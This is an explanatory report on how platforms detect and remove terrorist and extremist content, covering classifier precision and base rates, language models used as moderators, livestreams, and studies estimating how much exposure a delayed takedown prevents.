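Hash matching may soon spread to much smaller companies. Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, writes that Ofcom's new requirements on terrorist material apply to all file-sharing platforms. He expects many small services to have to choose between installing the technology, blocking British visitors and ignoring the fines.

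### Scoring new material

A classifier is a program that learns from examples, in this case many posts that people have labelled as terrorist content or harmless. During training, the program adjusts itself until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. It then gives each new post a score estimating how likely the post is to break the rules.

The company decides what happens at each score. Facebook described such a system in 2018 for posts that signalled support for ISIS or al-Qaeda, according to Macdonald and colleagues. It automatically removed posts with very high scores and sent other high-scoring posts to moderators to review in order of priority. To use invented thresholds, the system might delete posts scoring above 0.98 and queue those between 0.80 and 0.98 for review. Like YouTube, Facebook trained its software on posts it had removed.

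A classifier's training examples limit what it can learn. Researchers have no public collection of terrorist posts, so some search for telltale words, such as the titles of ISIS magazines, and miss posts on other subjects. Others collect every post from accounts that support a terrorist group and then have to remove the harmless ones by hand. Labelling posts accurately may also require people who know the ideology and the language, and few projects have enough such people.

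Training examples also become outdated. A classifier may learn that a town's name is a sign of extremism because ISIS controls the town. After ISIS loses the town, the name appears mostly in news about reconstruction, but the classifier still treats it as a sign of extremism. Retraining on recent posts helps, but the company may then have no chance to check how the updated classifier behaves before it affects users.

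### Why most flags can be wrong

Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. Because extremist posts are so rare, a classifier can have high recall and flag only a small share of harmless posts, yet still have very low precision.

Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

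- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The classifier correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless posts unflagged, but about ten of every eleven posts it flags are harmless. There are almost 10,000 harmless posts for every harmful one, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces about ten false flags for each harmful post.

The company can raise the score at which it flags a post. The first row below repeats the figures above, and the other two are invented to show the pattern.

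| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

No threshold is right for every purpose. If the software deletes posts without review, the company needs something like the high threshold, which leaves half the violations online. If people check every flag, the company can use the low threshold but has to pay for the checking. On a platform with 100 million posts a day and the same share of violations, the low threshold would produce about 109,500 flags a day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 230 moderators a full eight-hour shift, and posts would wait in the queue. This is why many platforms use two thresholds, as Facebook did.

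Precision also depends on where the company uses the classifier. In a forum where half of all posts break the rules, the low threshold would give a precision of 99.9%. The web as a whole is somewhere between that forum and the first example. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of the text that companies use to train language models, found about one extremist document in 2,000, which it treats as a lower bound from a small sample. At that rate, the low threshold would give a precision of about 32%.

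Published test results can therefore mislead, because researchers usually test on collections with a far higher share of harmful posts than real platforms have. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested models on 4,500 comments, of which 2,300 were toxic, meaning abusive but mostly unrelated to extremism. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 58%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless comments. At the same error rates, in a million posts containing 100 violations, it would correctly flag about 58 posts and wrongly flag about 39,000.

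A single summary score can hide the same weakness. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and is low if either is low. A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%. *Is a single model enough?* tested classifiers on the language of populist radical-right parties, which is political and mostly legal. The best model's average F1 was 0.73, including its score on ordinary text, but its F1 on the populist text it was supposed to find was 0.51.

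Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom will be able to require platforms to use accredited detection technology once the government has approved minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom gave its final advice on these standards in May 2026. Judging by the figures above, a standard should specify how rare violations are in the test, since a tool that does well on a balanced sample could still overwhelm a platform with false flags.

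### Language models as moderators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer another way to judge new material. The platform gives the model its written rules and a post, and asks whether the post breaks them. The model needs no collection of labelled examples, although examples can improve its answers. In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), Dave Willner, a former Facebook executive whose company sells such systems, says the main advantage is that a platform can reword a rule and test the new version immediately, whereas retraining older classifiers takes months.

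In January 2025 Meta said it was using language models to give a second opinion on some posts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught. It gives no figures for terrorist content. People still set the rules, train the models, and decide appeals over disabled accounts.

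Checking flagged posts with a second model can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. If a language model checked the 95 correct and 1,000 false flags from the low threshold, and confirmed 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false flags (invented rates), about 86 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 9% to 63%, while recall would fall only from 95% to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the language model doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier. If both misclassify the same sarcastic joke, the second check adds little.

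The most direct public evidence on extremist text comes from *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models could recognise the private vocabulary of two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. The researchers collected 19.4 million posts, and specialists in the groups' rhetoric labelled 3,050 candidate words from each forum as in-group language or not. The best of seven models, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80% on Incels words and 64% on Stormfront words. Incels users build many new words from familiar parts, which probably makes the words easier to guess. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

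The model correctly defined 45% of the Incels terms without context and 90% when given ten posts that used the term. Posts helped less reliably when models had to decide whether a word was in-group language. They raised recall but lowered precision, because the models also labelled more ordinary words as extremist.

de Kock and colleagues also found that older, smaller models improve with specialised training. They trained one further on the forum posts and then tested it on jihadist and far-right texts in English and French. It became better at grading how radical a text was and how urgently someone needed to respond to it, and F1 rose by 3.6% and 5.2% on the two tasks. Training on one ideology even helped with texts from another.

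Newer and larger models also miss some kinds of violent content. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested several on a public set of texts that OpenAI had labelled for its own moderation. They did reasonably well overall, but GPT-5.2 recognised only 35% of the texts labelled as graphic violence, and Llama 3.1 only 37% of those labelled as violence. The set covers violent text in general, and a model may draw the line in a different place from the people who wrote the labels. Even so, a platform that used either model to enforce those labels would miss almost two-thirds of the texts in that category.

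Leading AI systems also differ in what they classify as hate speech, according to a comparison by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Whether a hateful post stays up can therefore depend on which company's model the platform uses.

Most of the evidence on how well software detects extremist images and video comes from tests on other kinds of content. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested whether image-processing models could find material that advertisers might not want near their ads. Google's Gemini models found more than 90% of it, and in two categories they found at least as much as human reviewers did. OpenAI's GPT-4o found less but raised fewer false alarms. Extremist propaganda is probably harder to detect, because whether it breaks the rules depends more on the intention behind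 it than on what it shows.

Detection is least tested on video. *UNIVID* (2026), which presents a new video-moderation model, notes that the public test collections are mostly surveillance footage or artificial video, which look little like what users upload. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) reports that current video models are good at finding a moment or an object, but that researchers have paid little attention to meaning that comes from a combination of elements. Footage of a crowd leaving a mosque and a song about cleaning a house are each harmless, but together they can be a call to violence. A model that scores the pictures and the sound separately would pass both.

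### News, counter-speech, jokes and code

Many posts that look like extremist content come from people reporting on it or arguing against it. Hash matching can't separate these posts from extremist ones, because a clip has the same hash whether a journalist or an ISIS supporter posts it, even if only the supporter's post is illegal. Someone has to look at the account, the caption and the likely purpose. GIFCT leaves the decision to each company, which allows for this review if the company carries it out.

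Language models often confuse quoting a view with holding it. Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues found that even the newest commercial models typically misclassified counter-speech as the speech it criticised in at least 15–20% of cases, as Bernard reports. Asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced the errors. If all 1,000 false flags in the earlier example were counter-speech, and the language model wrongly confirmed 15–20% of them, 150 to 200 false flags would remain alongside the 86 correct ones. Precision would be 30–36% instead of 63%.

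Classifiers can also mistake friendly mentions of minorities for abuse. An engineer at Sony PlayStation said the company's classifiers scored friendly mentions of protected groups as probable discrimination because those groups had appeared mainly in abusive posts in the training examples. The company used a language model to write more balanced examples, which reduced the false alarms without missing more abuse. Classifiers trained mostly on jihadist propaganda could learn to flag ordinary religious words in the same way, and wrongful removals would then mainly harm Muslims.

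Detection software can wrongly flag harmless jokes and memes, and it can miss hateful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons that image-and-text models gave for their verdicts on hateful memes. The models tended to ignore irony and context. They gave too much weight to single words in some memes and missed coded hatred in others. Sometimes they reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. A test that counts only correct verdicts would miss these reasoning errors, which may lead to wrong verdicts on other memes.

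Software can miss a threat when it misinterprets coded language. One of the Incels posts that de Kock and colleagues gave to Llama 3.3 used a slang phrase for committing a mass murder. The model translated it as "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage", so a moderator who relied on the translation would have missed the reference to murder. Meta says its new systems are better at interpreting fast-changing code words and the slang of small subcultures, but it has published no test of this on extremist groups. Slang alone doesn't prove extremism, since members of these forums also use it to talk about exercise or films.

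Smaller languages have fewer training examples and fewer moderators who speak them. Meta's older systems covered about 80 languages, and the company says its new ones cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-4.1 could process every comment in the Balkan-language test, yet it missed more than 40% of the toxic ones. In the same test, adding context to an older model, GPT-3.5, raised the share of toxic comments it caught to 79%, but it also flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

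### Livestreams

A livestream has no finished file to compare with a database, so software has to judge the footage as it arrives, or moderators have to wait for a viewer to report it. In the Christchurch case, the first report reached Facebook 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Fewer than 200 people had watched it live, but a link to a copy was already on another site. In May 2022, Twitch cut off a gunman's stream from a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes, according to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022). Even so, GIFCT's members soon identified about 870 visually distinct images and videos connected with the attack.

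According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), between April 2023 and February 2024 livestreamed terrorist material could not be detected on WhatsApp, Meta's Messenger Rooms, or Telegram's group video calls and channel livestreams. End-to-end encryption also limits detection tools because it prevents the company itself from reading messages. Meta used such tools only on unencrypted parts of its services.

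After an attack, GIFCT can declare an incident, and its members then add hashes of the attacker's footage to its database, so the new footage becomes known material. GIFCT declared 14 incidents in 2025, and in two of them members could add hashes of the attacker's own footage. The later of the two was a stabbing that the attacker livestreamed in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December. By the end of the year, the database held 6,652 hashes from that attack.

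## How much exposure does removal prevent at a given delay?

Hashes of the Odintsovo footage let platforms block later copies, but they cannot undo the exposure of people who had already watched the livestream. Similarly, removing any post after it has gone live has no effect on earlier views. The exposure that a late removal prevents depends on how quickly the post draws its audience and how long it stays up.

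Researchers have estimated the effect of removal by building a mathematical model of how posts spread on Twitter, tracking posts that disappeared from Facebook, or simulating a social network and deleting posts from it after different delays. Most of the posts they studied were spam or were about climate change, American politics or vaccines. The only figure specific to terrorist content is a takedown delay on TikTok.

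### A post that leads to other posts

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model a harmful post much as epidemiologists model an infected person. People who see it respond with posts of their own, some of them also harmful, and these draw further responses. Mathematicians call this a self-exciting process because each event temporarily makes further events more likely.

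The potential harm of a post, n∗, is the average number of further harmful posts that it triggers directly if nobody removes it. Schneider and Rizoiu compare it to R0, the number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. Because n∗ counts only posts, a bomb-making manual that few people share would have a low potential harm.

If n∗ is 0.75, 100 harmful posts trigger 75 more, those 75 trigger about 56, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last because n∗ is below 1, and together they add up to 400 posts, including the first 100. In general, one post leads to 1/(1 − n∗) posts, counting itself, which is 4 in this case.

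If the platform deletes the post after a delay Δ, the post triggers only nΔ further posts directly:

nΔ = n∗ × (1 − (c/(c + Δ))^θ)

The part in the outer brackets is the share of direct responses that have arrived by the time of the deletion. The constant c is 30 seconds, which stands for the short wait before users respond. (It has nothing to do with the c in the earlier formula, the share of viewers who find a copy elsewhere.) The exponent θ describes how fast people lose interest. It follows from the post's half-life, the time in which the post draws half of the direct responses it will ever draw:

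half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)

Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform also removes every harmful follow-up post, each after the same delay. One post then leads to 1/(1 − nΔ) posts in total instead of 1/(1 − n∗). The harm reduction H is the share of posts that never appear:

H = (n∗ − nΔ)/(1 − nΔ)

To apply this to real discussions, they collected tweets from the second half of 2022 under hashtags that researchers and journalists had linked to harmful content. One set consisted of 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which climate change deniers use. The median discussion in it had an n∗ of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.48 minutes, or 449 seconds. For a removal after one hour, the calculation goes like this:

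1. The half-life gives 2^(1/θ) = 1 + 449/30 ≈ 16, so θ is about 0.25.
2. After 3,600 seconds, (30/3,630)^0.25 ≈ 0.301. About 70% of the direct responses have arrived, and nΔ = 0.75 × 0.699 ≈ 0.524.
3. H = (0.75 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.47.

The other set consisted of 278,899 tweets with #americafirst or a close variant, mostly about immigration and foreign policy. Its median n∗ was 0.44 and its median half-life 13.97 minutes. The same formula gives these results for the two topics:

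| Delay | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 44% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |

Even instant removal does not prevent 100% of posts, because the formula counts the original post, which is already published. If we count only the follow-up posts, removal after 24 hours prevents about 39% of them for #climatescam and 30% for #americafirst.

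Delay reduces the effect of removal most in the first minutes. For #climatescam, waiting ten minutes lowers the share of posts prevented by 17 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18 points lost in the 23 hours between the first hour and the end of the day. After that, the share falls very slowly. By the same formula, a platform that took a week to remove a #climatescam post would still prevent about 20% of the posts.

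Removal after a day still prevents some posts, even though the half-life is under eight minutes. By then 86% of the direct responses have arrived, but each of the remaining 14% would have led to further posts, and the platform also deletes earlier follow-ups before they have finished spreading. This is why H rises with n∗. If a post had the same half-life as #climatescam but an n∗ of 0.9, it would lead to 10 posts in total without removal and about 4.5 with removal after 24 hours, a reduction of 55%. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that even slow removal can work against the most contagious content, and that the people who flag content should concentrate on posts with an n∗ above 0.8.

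That advice is hard to follow early on, because n∗ describes how a discussion spreads and a new post has not spread yet. Discussions under the same hashtag also differed widely. For most discussions under #climatescam, removal after 24 hours would have prevented between 15% and 50% of the posts.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about follow-up posts. If the platform deletes only the original and leaves the posts it has already triggered, the harm reduction is n∗ − nΔ. For #climatescam, this lowers the reduction at 24 hours from 29% to 10%. Extremist videos often survive as re-uploads, so the lower figure may be more accurate for them unless hash matching catches the copies.

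Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they took it to be the EU's limit for removing flagged content. But that limit, like the EU's one-hour rule, starts running after publication, while their formula measures delay from publication itself. A platform that only just met the deadline would therefore prevent less exposure than they estimate for a 24-hour delay.

The half-life also varies between platforms, so a delay that is far too long on one can be acceptable on another. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. If a YouTube video were as contagious as a #climatescam tweet, the formula would give a reduction of about 64% for removal after 24 hours.

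Neither hashtag is a good stand-in for extremist content. Both cover mostly legal political arguments, and the model assumes that the harmless tweets spread in the same way as the harmful ones. The model is more useful for showing how delay, half-life and contagion interact than for predicting what would happen to an Islamic State video.

### What removal prevented on Facebook

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined real removals. It used data that other researchers had collected on about two million posts from the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers and political commentators. The posts date from 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, a period that includes the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January. They received 1.6 billion reactions, shares and comments, which the paper calls engagement.

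By September 2021, 10,811 of the posts had disappeared, 3,497 of them along with 14 entire pages and the rest individually. Facebook does not publish the reasons, and some owners delete their own posts. An American charity for missing children, for instance, takes down its appeals when the children are found. But posts on hundreds of different pages disappeared after similar lengths of time, which suggests that Facebook removed most of them.

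In the weeks before the riot, Facebook removed posts fairly quickly, and the median removed post was last visible 21 hours after publication. But users engaged with posts faster than Facebook removed them, and 90% of all engagement came within 30 hours of posting.

The researchers used the surviving posts on each page to estimate how much engagement a deleted post would have drawn if it had stayed up. Suppose a page's posts draw 1,000 reactions on average, 200 of them after the 21st hour. If Facebook deletes one of the page's posts at that point, the researchers count 200 prevented reactions. If the post had already drawn 800, its potential total was 1,000, and removal prevented 20% of it.

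The method was tested on 10,000 posts that Facebook had left up, by simulating their deletion at typical times and predicting the rest of their engagement. The predicted totals were within 5% of the true figures. Predictions for single posts were less accurate, so the method works better for large groups of posts than for individual ones.

Removal prevented 21% of the engagement with the 3,843 posts taken down individually before 4 January, and the other 79% had already happened. The 21% figure is often quoted for all 10,811 posts, but Goldstein and colleagues calculated it for this smaller group, which they chose to represent normal times.

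The average doesn't show the big difference between ordinary posts and viral ones, defined as posts with at least 14,600 engagements. Only 61 of the 3,843 posts were viral, but they had drawn 45% of the engagement. Facebook also took slightly longer to remove them, with a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained about 1,583 engagements and an ordinary one 7.5. Removing all 61 viral posts an hour earlier would have prevented roughly 97,000 engagements, compared with about 28,000 for the 3,782 ordinary posts.

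After the Capitol riot, Facebook removed many posts too late to prevent much engagement. It banned praise for the storming of the Capitol and calls to bring weapons to places in the United States. On 11 January, it announced that it would also remove posts with the slogan "Stop the Steal", which Donald Trump's supporters used for the false claim that he had won the election. Many older posts disappeared from the next day. Over four days, Facebook removed 1,075 posts that were more than 30 hours old and had already drawn about 2.5 million engagements. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that these removals prevented only 0.6% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have drawn.

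These posts are probably the closest in the data to extremist content, though the slogan itself was a political claim. The wider collection is mostly partisan news. Pages with a reputation for misinformation accounted for 66% of the engagement with removed posts, compared with 28% of the engagement with posts that stayed up.

The estimate of 21% has errors in both directions. It overstates the effect of removal because the researchers could check each post only once a day, so a post may have stayed up for many hours after they last saw it and drawn more engagement than they recorded. But the data also leave out posts that Facebook's software blocked at upload, and may leave out posts that Facebook deleted soon after publication, so the estimate understates the effect of moderation as a whole.

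Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, using data they collected for the purpose. They followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian between 17 June and 1 August 2023. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), they checked the English pages every six hours and the others every two, which left less time for a post to disappear unobserved.

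This measure, called prevented dissemination, is the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal stopped. The prediction comes from a machine-learning model that learned from millions of posts how engagement usually grows. If a post has 700 reactions when Facebook deletes it and the model predicts that it would have ended with 1,000, the prevented dissemination is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

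Edelson and colleagues found that removals prevented between 24% and 30% of predicted engagement. This is slightly better than the 21% from two and a half years earlier, but the pages and method differed, so the increase does not show that Facebook had improved. The median post drew half of its engagement within three hours, and posts drew 83.5% of their engagement within two days. Edelson told the university the problem is that "Facebook has a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation".

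Facebook removed few posts in any language: 12,864 in English (0.7%), 1,071 in Ukrainian (0.2%) and 2,223 in Russian (0.5%). According to Edelson, most of them were spam, such as clickbait and fraud. The study is therefore weak evidence about how quickly Facebook removes extremist material. The company may remove a call for violence faster than spam, or it may take longer because a person has to judge what the post means.

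How quickly posts draw engagement may be a better guide, because the feed treats a banned post much like any other until something flags it. Even this pattern may not apply perfectly to extremist posts. Researchers who traced about a billion reshared Facebook posts from around the 2020 US election found that misinformation spread more slowly than other material. It passed from person to person in long chains, while most other content went out from large pages to many followers at once. If extremist posts also spread in long chains, moderators have more time than the figures for news pages suggest.

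Both studies also measured engagement rather than exposure. Facebook did not share how many people viewed each post. If views accumulate at the same pace as reactions, the percentages hold for both. If people keep seeing a post after the reactions stop, removal prevents a larger share of exposure than of engagement.

### Delays in the EU's takedown records

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. The records contain the dates on which users posted the content and on which the platform acted. Researchers who audited a year of records on illegal content estimated the average takedown delay for five platforms:

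| Platform | Average delay |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

They obtained these averages by fitting a curve in which the share of posts still online after t days is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. With an average of 6 days, 85% of the illegal posts that TikTok eventually removed would still have been online after one day. With Facebook's average of 31 days, 97% would have been. The records contain more very long delays than the curve predicts, so the researchers consider their averages optimistic.

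The averages combine very different kinds of content. About 92% of the YouTube records that the audit broke down by type concern copyright, with an average delay of 276 days, so YouTube's overall average mainly reflects how long pirated material stays up. Hate speech on YouTube had an average delay of 12 days, based on only 763 records. Privacy violations averaged more than six years, presumably because people complained about old videos that few people still watched.

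The audit gives a removal time for terrorist content only for TikTok, which took an average of 8 days across 4,158 records. On the same curve, TikTok would have removed about 12% of these posts within the first day and half within five and a half days. It took about as long to remove hate speech (10 days) but much longer to remove content in the national security category (47 days).

The eight-day figure is limited evidence that platforms are slow to remove terrorist content. Platforms usually remove posts for breaking company rules, without deciding whether they are illegal. An execution video that TikTok deleted under its own rules may therefore not appear in the audit at all, and such removals may well be the quickest. Platforms also fill in the database themselves and do not all apply the categories in the same way.

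The records also don't show when the platform learned of the post. Companies report acting on most notifications within a day, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone has detected or reported the post.

The researchers then tested the effect of such delays in a simulated social network of about 10,000 accounts, each following about 180 others. At every step, some accounts published new posts, about 1% of them illegal, and others reshared posts from their feeds. In some runs the platform removed nothing, while in others it deleted each illegal post from every feed at once after a random delay. The average delay ranged from two hours to 739 days.

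In the study, removal with an average delay below nine hours cut prevalence (the share of content that was illegal), reach (how many accounts saw illegal content) and impressions (how many times accounts saw it) by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, removal cut reach and impressions by about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank as the delay grew, and was no longer noticeable beyond about 46 days. The average delays on TikTok and Facebook are short enough for removal to have some effect, while those on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are too long.

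The outcome hardly changed when the researchers varied the share of accounts posting illegal content from one in ten to one in a thousand. That matters for terrorist propaganda, which probably comes from a small number of committed accounts. Other simplifications are more serious. Accounts saw only posts from people they followed, not recommended posts from strangers, which make up much of what people see on TikTok. Illegal posts were also exactly as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing in reality, delay does more damage than it did in the simulation.

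The 46-day limit does not necessarily apply to all platforms. The researchers derived it from a network with activity modelled on Twitter data, and compared it with delays from services where content ages at different rates. YouTube videos draw viewers for longer than tweets do, so removing one after 46 days might still prevent some exposure. By 286 days, more than 30 YouTube half-lives have passed, and a typical video has probably reached nearly all its viewers.

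### Why the answers for one day differ

For a delay of about a day, these studies give answers between 13% and 60%:

| Evidence | Delay | Prevented | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu, #climatescam | Exactly 24 hours | 29% | Harmful posts |
| Schneider and Rizoiu, #americafirst | Exactly 24 hours | 13% | Harmful posts |
| Goldstein and colleagues, Facebook | Median of 21 hours or more | 21% | Reactions, shares and comments |
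| Simulation of illegal content | Random, averaging one day | About 60% | Accounts reached and views |

A small part of the gap comes from the difference between fixed and random delays. If every post stays up for exactly 24 hours, none is removed in the first few hours, when removal prevents the most exposure. If the delay is random and averages a day, 22% of posts are removed within six hours, while 37% stay up for more than a day. The early removals prevent far more exposure than the late ones let through after the first day. Using random delays in the formula for #climatescam raises H from 29% to about 33%.

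The treatment of copies matters more. In the simulation, the platform deletes a post and all its reshares at the same moment. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each follow-up post has its own 24 hours before removal, so a response published at hour 20 stays up until hour 44. If the platform never finds the follow-ups, the reduction drops to 10%. The Facebook studies counted engagement with the original post and did not follow re-uploaded copies, so they don't show how much copies matter.

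The simulated posts may also have spread too slowly. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, adapted the same simulation software to 819,952 real tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines in Italian. Their version matched the real data well in most respects, such as the balance between new posts and reshares, but the median time between a post and its first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation and about six minutes in the real data. They note that this does not matter for their own purposes, because they compared daily totals over months.

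This fault would matter a great deal for a study of delays measured in hours. If a simulated post waits five hours for its first reshare, removal after nine hours catches it early in its spread, while a real tweet would have finished most of its spread by then. On the half-lives that Schneider and Rizoiu cite, a tweet has passed through more than 20 of them in nine hours. The earlier simulation was a different version and may not have the fault to the same degree, but the finding that delays below nine hours prevent 95% or more needs to be checked against real posts before anyone relies on it.

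The percentage prevented also depends on what the researchers counted. A post that stays up for a day may get most of its likes in the first three hours but keep appearing in feeds, so removal could prevent a larger share of views than of likes. A count of posts includes the original, which removal cannot prevent, so the percentage is lower, especially for topics that hardly spread.

The Facebook studies are the best guide for a public post that a platform removes after about a day, because they measured real posts and removals. They suggest that removal prevents between a fifth and a third of the engagement. The simulation's 60% estimate assumes conditions that favour removal, above all that every copy disappears at once. For a video that people keep re-uploading, even a fifth may be too high.

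All these estimates may also be somewhat too high, because they assume that nothing replaces a post people did not see. Verdolotti and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating account bans instead of post removals. They banned the five accounts that a ranking method rated as the worst spreaders of vaccine content from unreliable sites, and measured the effect in two ways. First, they took a finished simulation and deleted everything the five accounts did after a certain day. Then they reran the simulation with the ban in force, so that the other accounts could react.

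With the best ranking method, removing the accounts from the data afterwards lowered the daily share of unreliable content by 7.5 percentage points, while banning them live lowered it by 5.9. The remaining accounts had reshared other unreliable posts instead, which wiped out about a fifth of the expected benefit. The Facebook studies also relied on past data. If the same loss applied to them, the 24–30% that Edelson and colleagues found would shrink to about 19–24%. This is only a rough indication because, unlike a ban, deleting a post leaves its author free to publish another.

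None of these studies measured radicalisation. They counted posts, reactions and views, and nobody asked the people who saw the posts, or those whom removal kept from seeing them, what they thought about violence. In the earlier formula, N × s × (1 − c) × p, they help to estimate only s, the share of viewers who have yet to see a post when the platform removes it. With the same invented values as before (10,000 viewers, half of whom would find a copy elsewhere, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that watching moves someone towards supporting violence), removal protects 1.25 people if s is 0.25 and 3 people if s is 0.6. The disagreement about delays therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.4, whereas p could easily be ten times higher or lower than one in a thousand, and is probably close to zero for climate denial or spam.

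## Can platforms catch extremist content before anyone sees it?

In a YouTube quarterly report published by March 2025, 55% of the removed videos had never been viewed. Removal prevented all exposure to those videos, so s in the earlier formula (the share of viewers who have yet to see the video) is 1. This looks far better than the result in the Facebook studies, where removal stopped between a fifth and a third of engagement. Part of the gap is real, because those studies could only follow posts that had gone live, and the rest depends on what the companies count.

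### Removals before the first view

YouTube removed 9.46 million videos in that quarter and sorted them by the number of views each had drawn:

| Views before removal | Share of removed videos | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.88% | 5,190,000 |
| 1–10 | 25.33% | 2,400,000 |
| 11–100 | 9.47% | 896,000 |
| 101–1,000 | 6.47% | 612,000 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2.58% | 244,000 |
| More than 10,000 | 1.27% | 120,000 |

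Four out of five removed videos had ten views or fewer. But the 120,000 videos in the last row together drew at least 1.2 billion views, while the 2.4 million videos with one to ten views drew at most 24 million. As on Facebook, a small number of posts account for much of the exposure.

These figures cover all of YouTube's rules, and more than half of the removals were for child safety. YouTube removed 328,021 videos (3.5% of the total) for promoting violence or violent extremism. The report lists removals by reason and by views, but not by both together, so it doesn't show how many of the extremist videos people had watched. If they followed the general pattern, about 148,000 had at least one view, and about 4,200 had more than 10,000 views each, for a total of at least 42 million views.

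The true figures could be better, because software easily recognises old propaganda that supporters upload again, or worse, because a person often has to judge what a new speech means.

The table also omits the 54 million videos that disappeared in the same quarter when YouTube closed whole channels. That is nearly six times as many as it removed one by one. YouTube closed 46,777 channels for violent extremism.

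The share of removed videos that had no views used to be higher. According to YouTube's revision notes, it was 74.8% in late 2017, 80.5% in spring 2019 and 64.7% at the end of 2019. The share can fall even when detection improves. If software gets better at finding old videos, which people have usually watched, a smaller share of removals will have no views, but less banned material will remain on the site.

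TikTok gave this kind of explanation when it removed fewer videos before their first view in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reasoning is sound, though it also suits the company. A few months earlier, 92.9% of the videos TikTok removed in Kenya were taken down before anyone had viewed them, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025).

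TikTok's headline measure is the share of flagged videos it removes within 24 hours of posting. This was 93.4% in the last quarter of 2025 and 94.4% in the first quarter of 2026, as IT-Online reported. TikTok removed 184 million videos in that first quarter, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, so the 5.6% that stayed up for more than a day amounts to roughly 10 million videos. It also restored 8.8 million videos after further review. These figures cover all of TikTok's rules, from nudity to misinformation, and may be a poor guide to how quickly it removes extremist content.

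### What the proactive rate leaves out

Companies also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.3% in early 2026. YouTube's automated systems first flagged 96.5% of the videos it removed.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a separate proactive rate for terrorism and organised hate, covering content that praises, supports or represents people and groups engaged in either. It leaves out content about other organisations that Meta bans as dangerous, including those involved in mass murder. Posts celebrating attackers who have no clear ideology may therefore be missing from these figures.

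A platform can have a high proactive rate even if extremist content draws millions of views before it is removed. Suppose a recruitment film stays up for a week and gets three million views before the platform's software detects it. If no viewer has reported the film, its removal counts as proactive, just as if the software had blocked it at upload. This matters especially for extremist content, because supporters have little reason to report a film they like. A film that circulates only among sympathisers could stay up for months and still raise the company's proactive rate once the software removes it.

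The proactive rate also doesn't count extremist content that nobody found. Suppose users upload 1,000 extremist videos. Software finds 495 and users report another five. The platform removes all 500 and has a proactive rate of 99%, although half of the videos are still online. If the software had found only 99 and users had reported one, the rate would also have been 99%, with 900 videos still online.

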